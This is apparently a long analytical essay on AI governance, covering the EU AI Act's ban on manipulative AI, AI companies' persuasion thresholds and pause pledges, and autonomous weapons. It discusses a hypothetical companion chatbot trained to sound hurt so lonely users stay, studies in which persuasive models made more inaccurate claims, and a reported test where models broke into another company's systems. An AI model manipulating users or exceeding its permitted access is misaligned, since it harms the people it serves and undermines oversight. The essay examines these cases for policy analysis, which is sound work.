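Suppose the regulator starts with a 20% suspicion that a service is manipulative, or odds of 1 to 4, and an honest service satisfies 90% of its users. If a crude manipulator satisfies only 45%, one satisfied answer halves the odds to 1 to 8, or about 11%. Ten satisfied answers in a row would almost clear the service. A perfect manipulator satisfies at least as many users as an honest service. If it satisfies exactly 90%, the suspicion stays at 20% however many users the regulator asks. These numbers are invented, but the result holds for any survey that both services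 would pass equally often.

A regulator would need evidence that does not depend on users' opinions. A company can randomly assign users to different versions of a system and compare what they do. This would show whether a version changes behaviour, but good arguments change behaviour too, so somebody would also have to examine how the version changes it and what the company trained the system to maximise. Another test is to tell people about the influence and see whether it still works. A sound argument should still work, but the warning experiment suggests that a subliminal message would not.

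The definition also covers too much. Most people endorse many beliefs they learned from their parents and could never trace how they came to hold them. A law against manipulation needs a further criterion to distinguish manipulation from upbringing or good teaching. Klenk's criterion would be whether the influencer cares about giving good reasons, while the AI Act's is harm.

### The elements of the EU ban

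Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, and a system violates it only if it meets all of the provision's elements. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which the Commission approved in draft that month, explain these elements. *Prohibited AI practices* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) notes that the guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice may read the law differently.

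The ban covers putting a system on the market as well as using it, so it applies at an earlier stage than the ban on live facial recognition, which covers only use. Scientific research is exempt.

**Technique.** The system must use techniques that are subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive. The provision's first draft mentioned only subliminal techniques and required intent, according to *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). The final wording is closer to the philosophers' accounts, since deception is a kind of trickery, and people can notice a manipulative technique but be unable to resist it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) recommended calling a technique subliminal whenever people are unaware of the manipulation, even if they notice the sound or image that carries it. The Commission's similarly broad reading includes drawing people's attention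 to one thing so that they miss another.

No human has to intend the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The Commission says a system may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data, or because human raters rewarded them. It excludes manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided the company has taken suitable precautions.

**Distortion of behaviour.** The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting what people do, so a minor influence is not enough. The Commission borrows from consumer law, under which a regulator need only show that a practice is likely to sway an average consumer. Because AI can tailor messages to one person, a regulator may instead consider the effect on that person.

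The ban applies only if a system distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. According to the Commission, an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the system might affect one's own behaviour. Few users of any chatbot know how it might affect their behaviour. The ban does not cover lawful persuasion.

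**Significant harm.** The resulting behaviour must cause somebody significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. It judges significance by how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people suffer it and how vulnerable they are. Bruises would not normally count, but psychological damage that builds up slowly can count.

That list does not include loss of autonomy. The Commission says one purpose of the ban is to protect autonomy, yet loss of autonomy triggers the ban only if it leads to some other harm.

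Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, whatever technique the systems use. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the ban still requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. The law firm Freshfields gives the example of insurance software that exploits poorer customers' situation to charge them more.

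Neither paragraph makes an exception for benefits, so a system that meets every element of the ban is illegal no matter how much good it does for other users. Few systems are likely to meet them all.

### A chatbot that exploits loneliness

Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot for a flat monthly fee and trains it to maximise the time people spend talking to it. The training leads it to sound hurt when lonely users say goodbye, because they then stay longer. One such user, a healthy woman of 45, now talks to it for an extra hour every evening, or 365 hours a year. She sees her friends a little less often and calls the chatbot the best part of her day.

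The chatbot probably uses a manipulative technique, because it plays on an emotional weakness, and it does not matter that no engineer planned this. An extra hour a day is more than a minor influence, and the company could confirm that the pleas cause it by removing them for some users. It is harder to settle whether her decision is impaired. She knows she is talking to a machine that urges her to stay, but she does not know that training selected its hurt tone because that tone works on lonely people.

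The case against the chatbot fails because it does not show harm. The woman is not ill, has lost no money and does not think she is worse off. In the Commission's example of harm, a companion app makes users so dependent that they may become suicidal or a danger to others.

The result would be different for a 15-year-old who stopped sleeping and began to hurt himself after the same pleas. Article 5(1)(a) would probably apply, and Article 5(1)(b) might too because of his age. Loneliness alone is probably not enough for Article 5(1)(b), since people of any age, health or income can be lonely.

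A regulator would judge the system by all its users. If one in 10,000 came to serious harm, a service with a million users would seriously harm 100 people, and the company would have to act. It could train the chatbot to recognise people at risk and let them leave, while still pleading with everyone else to stay. That would prevent real suffering, but it would also make the manipulation of the other users easier to defend in law. The harm requirement therefore allows more manipulation as the system gets better at recognising people at risk.

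### Should the ban require harm?

Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, doubts that the ban will stop the damage that chatbots do slowly. A chatbot can reinforce a person's low mood over months or years through conversations that each seem insignificant. The Act does cover harm that accumulates, but a regulator would still have to link it to the manipulation. Krook also thinks that telling people they are talking to a machine does little good, and cites evidence that such labels can make them trust it more.

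Krook accepts that harm matters but objects that the Act will miss some of it. A more basic objection is that manipulation wrongs people even when it leaves them no worse off. EU law already follows that principle in broadcasting, where it bans subliminal television advertising outright. Article 5(1)(a) bans the same technique in a chatbot only if the provision's other elements, including significant harm, are present.

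The Commission wants authorities to read the bans narrowly, partly because breaking them carries the Act's highest fines. Another reason for caution is that philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that few people would accept that rational persuasion is the only legitimate influence. Without a harm requirement, a ban on manipulation might extend to ordinary advertising or a charity's photograph of a starving child. The requirement also gives courts something they can observe.

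Milder manipulation can still be illegal under the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, which does not require significant harm. In its 2021 guidance, the Commission treats continuing to use a service as a decision that companies may not unfairly distort. A consumer authority could therefore investigate the companion chatbot even if the AI Act allowed it. Some campaigners want the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU consumer law, to add a duty of care for AI systems in emotionally sensitive settings.

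The harm requirement makes the most sense for "purposefully manipulative" techniques, because nobody can say exactly which techniques those are. It is harder to justify for subliminal messages, which a regulator can identify without measuring harm. It protects least against perfect manipulation, because people who endorse the result seldom show the psychological damage the Act requires.

### Enforcement by December 2026

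A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce the bans against most AI systems. The Commission's AI Office oversees systems whose maker also built the underlying model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Which authority oversees the companion chatbot would therefore depend on whether the company had built its own model or licensed one.

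The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff. On 29 August the Office sent companies its first formal requests for information, on safety and security and on copyright in training data. Manipulation is not among the topics Mondaq lists.

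On 2 December 2026 the list of banned practices grew to include AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports.

No authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 5(1)(a) or (b) by early December 2026. Italy's data-protection authority fined the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million in 2025, but it did so under privacy law, partly for failing to check users' ages properly. Under the AI Act, anyone can complain to a national authority, which can also open a case without a complaint. If a chatbot's users are content, an authority will probably have to do that and get its evidence from the company's records.

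## Limits on persuasive ability in AI companies' release rules

The EU bans manipulative AI only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. In December 2023, OpenAI set itself a stricter rule, promising not to release a model that was too persuasive, whether or not it had harmed anyone. It dropped the rule in April 2025, about a year before researchers reported that AI systems could out-persuade world-class debaters. Those systems are still far from irresistible, and most of their effect fades within months. Nobody has yet found a good way to decide how persuasive a model can be before it should be withheld.

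### Testing for a dangerous ability

A capability threshold ties a company's decisions about a model to what the model can do. The company names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and describes the level at which that ability would become unacceptable. It then tests each new model, ideally in a version trained or prompted to show as much of the dangerous ability as possible. If the model reaches that level, the company must add safeguards before releasing it or, at the highest levels, before developing it further.

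Few laws restrict AI systems based on what they can do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studied places with no leading AI developer of their own, including the EU, and found that prohibitions there cover what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do. Authorities usually can't enforce a ban on misuse until somebody misuses the system, but a capability threshold can prevent its release.

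### OpenAI's four levels of persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models that act autonomously, and persuasion. OpenAI rated each risk low, medium, high or critical. It rated persuasion by the kind of human persuasion a model could replace at almost no cost. A low-rated model was about as persuasive as a poor article, a medium one matched a newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with a random person, and a high one matched "a country-wide change agent". A critical model could get almost anyone to act on a belief "that goes against their natural interest", and OpenAI thought it would be a powerful weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets.

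OpenAI would not release a model rated high or continue developing one rated critical. Both rules applied to the rating after safeguards, so the company could still release a highly persuasive model if safeguards lowered its rating to medium. One safeguard it suggested was to release a model only to trusted parties. That makes less sense for persuasion than for biological weapons. A trusted biologist won't build a weapon, but a trusted government or political party might use the model as intended, on people who had no say in who was trusted.

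The test did not count benefits, so it was formally a veto. But OpenAI's leaders could change the framework, and they made the final decision about each model unless the board overruled them.

The persuasion rule never stopped a release. In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o barely medium for persuasion. The model's writing was no more persuasive on average than that of human professionals, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI also rated o1 and GPT-4.5 medium, and it released no model rated high.

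### Why OpenAI dropped the category

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI now sets thresholds only for harms that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI says persuasion does not meet these criteria but does not specify which ones it fails.

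Severity alone probably does not explain why persuasion was dropped, because the 2023 version defined catastrophic harm similarly and still included persuasion. The other criteria are harder for persuasion to meet, because propagandists existed long before AI and misled voters can change their minds. Neither version counts damage to people's judgement as a harm in itself.

OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards for recording where a picture or video came from. It said it would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave; a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations of covert influence operations. These measures restrict what models and customers do, but a model's persuasive ability no longer counts against its release.

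Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, suggested in Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds the company's reasons unconvincing. He accepts that the persuasion OpenAI has in mind is mundane and reversible but does not expect it to stay that way. A threshold is meant to catch future models, so the mild effects of current ones are a poor reason to remove it.

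The 2025 version was still in force in late 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how it meets Californian and EU requirements, and said there that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August the company announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, but it does not appear to have published the new version by early December. It updated the Model Spec in October. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that human agency is now one of the document's five core values and that models should help users make their own decisions. OpenAI admits that its current models do not fully reflect the new text.

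### Google DeepMind's threshold and the EU code

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and severe harm would be reasonably likely to result. Google would then have to judge its safeguards adequate before a general release. It reported that Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, had not reached the threshold.

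OpenAI's old levels measured only how persuasive a model was. Google also asks whether the persuasion would cause severe harm, so a very persuasive model could pass if Google thought its persuasion was unlikely to cause such harm. Google's threshold has the same weakness as the harm requirement in the AI Act.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires developers of the most powerful models to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, which it describes as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers. Each developer sets its own limit for acceptable risk and promises not to proceed with a model that exceeds it. OpenAI signed the code, so it has to assess harmful manipulation for the EU even though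 its own framework leaves that risk out.

The code calls for "state of the art" methods in the assessment but does not define them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note this gap in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* and find no consensus among experts on what those methods are.

### What makes conversational AI persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the question. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them of a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared their answers with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion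 by about 9 points.

Tailoring an AI's arguments to each listener, which many people fear, added less than half a point to their persuasive effect. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training that shapes how a model responds, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart. Models were also more persuasive when the researchers told them to rely on facts and evidence (10.6 points) than when told only to be as persuasive as possible (8.3 points).

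The researchers also built a second model that predicted which of several replies would persuade the listener most. With its help, a small, freely available model improved from about 6 points to 9 and matched an earlier version of GPT-4o. Release rules at large companies would not stop others from doing the same, because the small model is already public.

Greater persuasiveness came with somewhat lower accuracy. Across the whole study, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share was 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a system combining the most persuasive methods would move opinion by 15.9 points and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

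False claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making as many claims as possible.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. They first released their results in June 2026 and added a follow-up that September. Across four experiments, 6,923 people exchanged text messages with a persuader without being told whether it was human. Three of the experiments measured opinions on ten policy questions.

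The 56 debaters who served as human persuaders included four world champions. They chose the ten questions, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
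|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage came largely from its speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the AI had to write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Under those limits, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

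The fourth experiment measured donations to Save the Children. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years and compared them with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. On average, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than people who had chatted about something unrelated, and those who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more.

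### The distance from perfect manipulation

The AI in these experiments fell well short of perfect manipulation, in which people endorse the result without detecting the manipulation. Fewer than half (48%) of those who began by opposing the position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. The AI also worked mainly by offering many claims in support of a position, which is a fairly visible technique.

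Most of the effect also faded within five to ten months of the conversations. When the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

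The AI did come close to undetectable influence in one respect, though. Participants could see that somebody was arguing with them, but they could not tell when the argument rested on errors. They were almost as likely to suspect a truthful partner of making things up as an inaccurate one, and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with feeling they had learned a lot.

### Why persuasion is hard to gate

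These results show that OpenAI's old levels would have been little help. The AI was clearly more persuasive than a conversation with a randomly chosen person, so it exceeded the standard for medium. It was nowhere near the critical level, since it did not convert most opponents and the most it got anyone to do was give a pound to charity. Whether it reached the high level depends on how it compares with a country-wide change agent, and researchers cannot recruit a sample of such people for an experiment.

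Biological weapons have a more natural threshold than persuasion, because the aim is to stop someone from building a working weapon they could not otherwise have made. Persuasion is a matter of degree, and a shift of 13 points differs from a shift of 8 only in size. A company could set the threshold at the best human performance, which AI has now passed in text conversations. But AI's margin over elite debaters was about 5 points, measured just after the conversation.

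A model's persuasive ability is also a poor guide to how much it changes public opinion. Suppose one model has 10,000 conversations and moves each listener by 13 points, while another has 10 million and moves each by 4. The second shifts opinion about 300 times as much in total, yet only the first might fail a test of persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise note that the number of people who see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is.

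Persuasive ability also has good uses. Chatbots can talk people out of conspiracy theories as well as into them, and a health service could use a persuasive model to answer parents' worries about vaccines. The experiment with slower AI suggests that a limit might also reduce how much people learn. Reducing the AI's speed and the length of its messages removed its advantage over debaters, but people's ratings of how much they had learned fell by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale. Some of that learning may have been false, since people could not recognise inaccurate claims.

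A company could instead set a limit on inaccurate claims, which researchers already know how to measure. That would be worth doing, but it would test quality rather than persuasive ability. A model that changed people's minds using only true facts, selected to favour one side, would pass easily.

Finally, nobody knows which effect a threshold should be based on. The immediate effect overstates the harm of a single conversation, because most of that effect fades. The lasting effect may understate the harm of a chatbot that people use every day, since researchers have not tested whether repeated conversations sustain the change or add to it. The participants were also paid, and their conversations had a median length of 14 minutes. Few people may be willing to argue about policy with a machine for that long in their own time, although a companion chatbot would not have trouble getting people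 to talk for that long.

### Rules that companies can rewrite

Even a well-designed threshold would face commercial pressure. A persuasive model is valuable to the company that builds it, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A company that limited its models' persuasiveness would give up some of that influence, and it could later remove the limit.

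In 2023 Anthropic made the best-known pledge of this kind, promising to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their abilities. The pledge did not cover persuasion. In an October 2024 revision, Anthropic said it did not yet understand models' persuasive ability well enough to make commitments about it.

Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Under its new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

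Anthropic may be right about the effects of stopping alone, but it already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. An unconditional pledge matters most when others refuse to stop, and Anthropic will now pause only when doing so would hurt it less.

OpenAI has had a similar exception since April 2025. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, as long as this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change and still protect the public better than the rival does. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, objects in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the 2025 version does not say how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment".

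However, companies do sometimes stop. In August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused some of its training, partly because its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI also holds back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

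These pauses must have been costly, so OpenAI's rules are more than public relations. But the company stopped after an attack that it could not ignore, and it began rewriting the framework just as its models were reaching the framework's thresholds. Persuasion is less likely to produce such an obvious incident, and OpenAI's framework no longer includes a persuasion threshold.

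## Autonomous weapons and objections to machines that outperform soldiers

Some roboticists expect weapons to become better than soldiers at sparing civilians. Many critics of autonomous weapons would still oppose them, because they think a human should decide whether another human dies. That objection supports a veto however well the weapons perform, but it is hard to defend to civilians whom a better weapon would have saved. The practical case for a ban is stronger, because an army can get much of the benefit of these weapons while a human still approves each attack. Governments have discussed rules since 2014. In November 2026 they agreed only to spend two more years working on an agreement that may not be binding.

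### What makes a weapon autonomous

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without further human intervention. It fires when its sensors detect something that matches a "target profile", such as the shape or heat of a tank. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2021), which promotes the laws of war, considers a weapon autonomous if no person chooses the specific target. The user doesn't know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where.

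A remotely piloted drone may carry the same camera and missile as an autonomous weapon, but its pilot picks the target and fires, perhaps from another continent. Some autonomous weapons work without AI, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. A landmine, which explodes under whoever steps on it, is a crude example. Many drones in Ukraine are harder to classify because software takes control for the last 500 metres of their approach, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). If the operator had already picked the target, the drone is not autonomous by the Red Cross's definition.

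Navies have long used autonomous guns to shoot down incoming missiles. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) says that armed forces typically use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians and with a supervisor who can intervene. Some borders and bases also have remote-controlled guns that pick out human targets but wait for an operator to authorise the shot. A software upgrade or a change of doctrine could remove the operator. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that, according to activists, drones able to strike independently have already appeared in some conflicts, though not widely.

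### Objections that better engineering could answer

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to spare soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. An autonomous weapon might misclassify a farmer's tool as a rifle, or fail to detect a surrender. The laws also forbid an attack if the attackers expect civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. That judgement would be harder to automate than recognising a rifle, because it depends on the purpose of the attack.

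Unpredictability is a related problem. If a weapon's software learns during use, its user may not know what will trigger a strike and so may be unable to limit the damage. Anthropic raises this kind of objection when it refuses to let its models power fully autonomous weapons, saying the models are not yet reliable enough.

These are harms from failure, but the Red Cross doubts that better engineering would reduce them much. It argues that autonomy makes attacks less precise because the user knows less about the eventual target. The user does know less, but that doesn't settle how many civilians would die, because a frightened soldier who chooses his own target can also choose badly.

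### Objections that would remain

The philosopher Robert Sparrow asked in *Killer Robots* (2007) who would be responsible for a machine's war crime. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers after they have surrendered, because its software calculates that guarding them would be too great a military burden. The programmers could not have predicted what a learning system would do, and may have warned the army about the risk. The commander launched the aircraft but did not choose this target. Punishing the aircraft would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who acts independently but can't bear full responsibility. He concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

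The law could partly answer Sparrow's objection. A state could make commanders liable for whatever their weapons do, much as owners are liable for dangerous animals. Sparrow would reply that it is unfair to punish a commander for a crime he could neither foresee nor prevent. But a government can compensate victims without blaming anyone, and more reliable weapons would mean fewer such crimes.

Peter Asaro, another philosopher, argues in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that people have a duty not to give a machine the authority to start using lethal force. A killing is arbitrary, in his view, unless a human has considered whether it is justified in that case. He compares this to a criminal trial, where people must weigh the evidence before the state takes away someone's liberty. A more accurate machine would not meet his objection, because he requires a human to make the decision.

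Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, brought these concerns to the Human Rights Council in 2013. In his report, he conceded that robots would not kill out of panic or revenge, and that they do not rape. But he asked whether letting machines decide whom to kill might be inherently wrong even if they saved lives overall. If it is, he wrote, no level of technical competence could justify using them. Few official documents contain such a plain veto. Heyns left the question open, however, and recommended only that countries halt development and use until they had agreed on a legal framework.

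In later work Heyns put more weight on the target's dignity, arguing that a person selected by a machine is only data in the decision and has nobody to ask for mercy. Critics can reply that artillery crews also kill people they never see. Defenders can answer that the crew's commander at least judged the attack worth making, and that the crew could have refused to fire. But neither point helps the person being shelled, who has no more chance to plead than the machine's target does.

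The possibility of refusal matters more when a government turns its weapons on its own people. Soldiers sometimes refuse to shoot at a crowd, and rulers who depend on them must consider this. Heyns warned that states could use autonomous weapons to suppress opponents at home. More reliable weapons would then be more dangerous, because a weapon that always worked would carry out even the orders that soldiers might refuse.

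L'Osservatorio, summarising a Red Cross discussion of ethics, lists the loss of human agency, the loss of dignity and the erosion of moral responsibility as the main arguments against autonomous weapons. "Agency" there mostly means the attacker's control over the use of force. The people under attack also lose some agency because they can't contest the decision, but they couldn't contest a soldier's decision to shoot either. The loss is clearest for citizens who might otherwise have resisted their government.

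### Arkin's case for the machine

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, begins his argument with how badly soldiers behave. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that troops should treat civilians with dignity and respect. About one in ten admitted mistreating civilians. He argues that a robot would feel no fear or anger and would not need to shoot first to protect itself. It could wait until it was sure, even if waiting meant the enemy destroyed it.

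In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks each planned attack against the laws of war and the mission's orders. The weapon can fire only if the attack passes this check. In one simulation, the governor blocked an attack on enemy fighters at a funeral because they were in a cemetery.

Arkin claims only that such a machine might do better than people, not that it would be perfect. The survey shows that soldiers often fall short, but a simulation cannot show that a robot would do better in a real city. A cemetery is also an easy case, since a programmer can mark it on a map. Arkin accepts that nobody should deploy the weapons until they meet the required standard, so he has supported a moratorium while opposing a ban.

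The Red Cross thinks that comparing robots with humans is misleading, because humans are responsible for the attack either way. It would instead compare people who choose the targets of the weapons they use with people who don't. That describes responsibility more accurately, but Arkin's argument would still apply if the second group killed fewer civilians.

### If the weapon halved civilian deaths

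Suppose an army could win a war with weapons under human control and kill 1,000 of the 100,000 civilians in the area. With autonomous weapons it could win the same war and kill 500. A ban would then result in 500 more civilian deaths. Nobody can say in advance who those people are, but each civilian's risk of death is 1% with the ban and 0.5% without it.

Every civilian therefore has a good reason to want the autonomous weapons. Supporters of a ban could say that it protects people from the indignity of death by machine, but most civilians would presumably give up that protection to halve their risk of dying. This is the best argument against a ban, and it counts even if Asaro is right that such killings are wrong.

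Supporters of a ban can question the assumption that autonomous weapons would leave the war otherwise unchanged. Heyns warned that leaders may be readier to fight if weapons spare their own soldiers. If each attack killed half as many civilians but the army made three times as many attacks, civilian deaths would rise by 50%. The worry about more fighting is serious, but it is only a prediction.

Asaro would answer that the duty is also owed to enemy soldiers, who gain nothing from the lower risk to civilians. In his comparison with trials, a defendant could insist on a human judge even if software convicted half as many innocent people. But an innocent defendant might well choose the software. Enemy soldiers are also lawful targets whether a person or a machine selects them, so their complaint is only about how the decision is made. Anyone who defends a veto on this ground must hold that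 this complaint outweighs any number of civilian lives, and few people would be willing to say that to the 500.

A more persuasive answer is that a ban need not result in all 500 deaths. An army could keep the software and require a human to approve every attack it proposes. The human could reject attacks but not add any, so the approved attacks would kill no more civilians than the machine would have killed alone. Arkin's governor would also work on a weapon under human control, where it could stop a soldier from firing on a cemetery. The Red Cross similarly says that limits on autonomy don't prevent armies from using new technology to aim better.

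Human approval has drawbacks, though. It takes time and usually needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam. An army that loses the link may shell the area instead and kill more people. Tired operators may also approve whatever the software suggests, in which case a human decides in name only. Some of the 500 would therefore still die because of the ban. Nobody knows how many, and supporters should admit that the number may not be small.

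Opponents can still argue that nobody could verify before deployment that the weapons would save as many lives as promised. Tests on a range differ from a war, and governments that want the weapons have a reason to exaggerate. Evidence from the battlefield is also poor. According to Mother Jones, a UN report attributed more than 80% of 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026 to drone strikes. That figure includes strikes by semi-autonomous drones, but it can't show whether autonomy increased or reduced the harm. The rule would also have to cover governments that want to kill civilians, which more accurate weapons would help them do.

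These practical reasons are enough to justify a strict ban on weapons that target people, at least for now. They would weaken if independent investigators could show that autonomous weapons saved many lives that would be lost if human approval were required. Asaro's duty would remain as strong, but it is not enough to justify the ban on its own.

### What the Red Cross wants to prohibit

One of the two bans the Red Cross proposes covers weapons whose effects users can't adequately understand, predict or explain. This ban addresses the objection about unpredictability. It also addresses part of Sparrow's objection, because investigators who can't explain why a weapon struck somebody will struggle to hold anyone responsible. A manufacturer could avoid the ban by building a more predictable weapon.

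The other ban covers weapons that target people directly, however well they work. In 2021 the Red Cross based it on "ethical considerations to safeguard humanity" as well as on legal protection for civilians and for soldiers who can no longer fight. The ban therefore rests partly on the objection to letting machines decide on deaths and partly on a legal objection that engineers might answer. The 2026 paper leaves the ethical concerns outside its scope and relies on the law, stressing that a person's status can change quickly before a strike, for example when a fighter surrenders. As with Europe's ban on BST, the grounds that fit existing law have become more prominent.

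Neither ban makes an exception for benefits, so both would work as vetoes. But the second does not fully protect human dignity, because the Red Cross would restrict autonomous attacks on military objects without forbidding them all. An autonomous weapon could still kill a warship's crew without any human having chosen the ship or the people aboard as targets.

### The 1995 ban on blinding lasers

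The Red Cross cites blinding lasers as proof that governments can ban a weapon before armies use it widely. A laser can destroy a person's retina from a distance, and doctors usually can't repair the damage. By the early 1990s several countries were developing lasers for this purpose. In October 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, agreed to prohibit them. The new protocol took effect in 1998. It forbids countries to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but doesn't forbid developing them.

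Blinding lasers cause harm when they work as intended, so a more accurate laser blinds more people. The ban on them also faced a version of the argument about saving lives, because a soldier blinded by a laser survives, while one hit by a bullet may not. Governments banned the lasers anyway, so they will sometimes refuse a weapon even if the alternative could kill more people.

States gave up little by banning blinding lasers. Armies already had rifles, and they could keep lasers for measuring distances, guiding bombs and dazzling people temporarily. The protocol does not prohibit permanent blinding that is a side effect of lawful use. Generals also had to consider their own troops, since an enemy with cheap lasers could have blinded thousands of them. The United States had resisted a ban but changed its position in 1995, and the Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that autumn.

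Autonomy is more valuable and harder to define. It lets weapons react faster and keep attacking when the enemy jams communications, and it lets an army operate more of them than it has pilots for. It also consists largely of software, so an inspector can't tell by looking at a drone whether it needs a human's permission to fire.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

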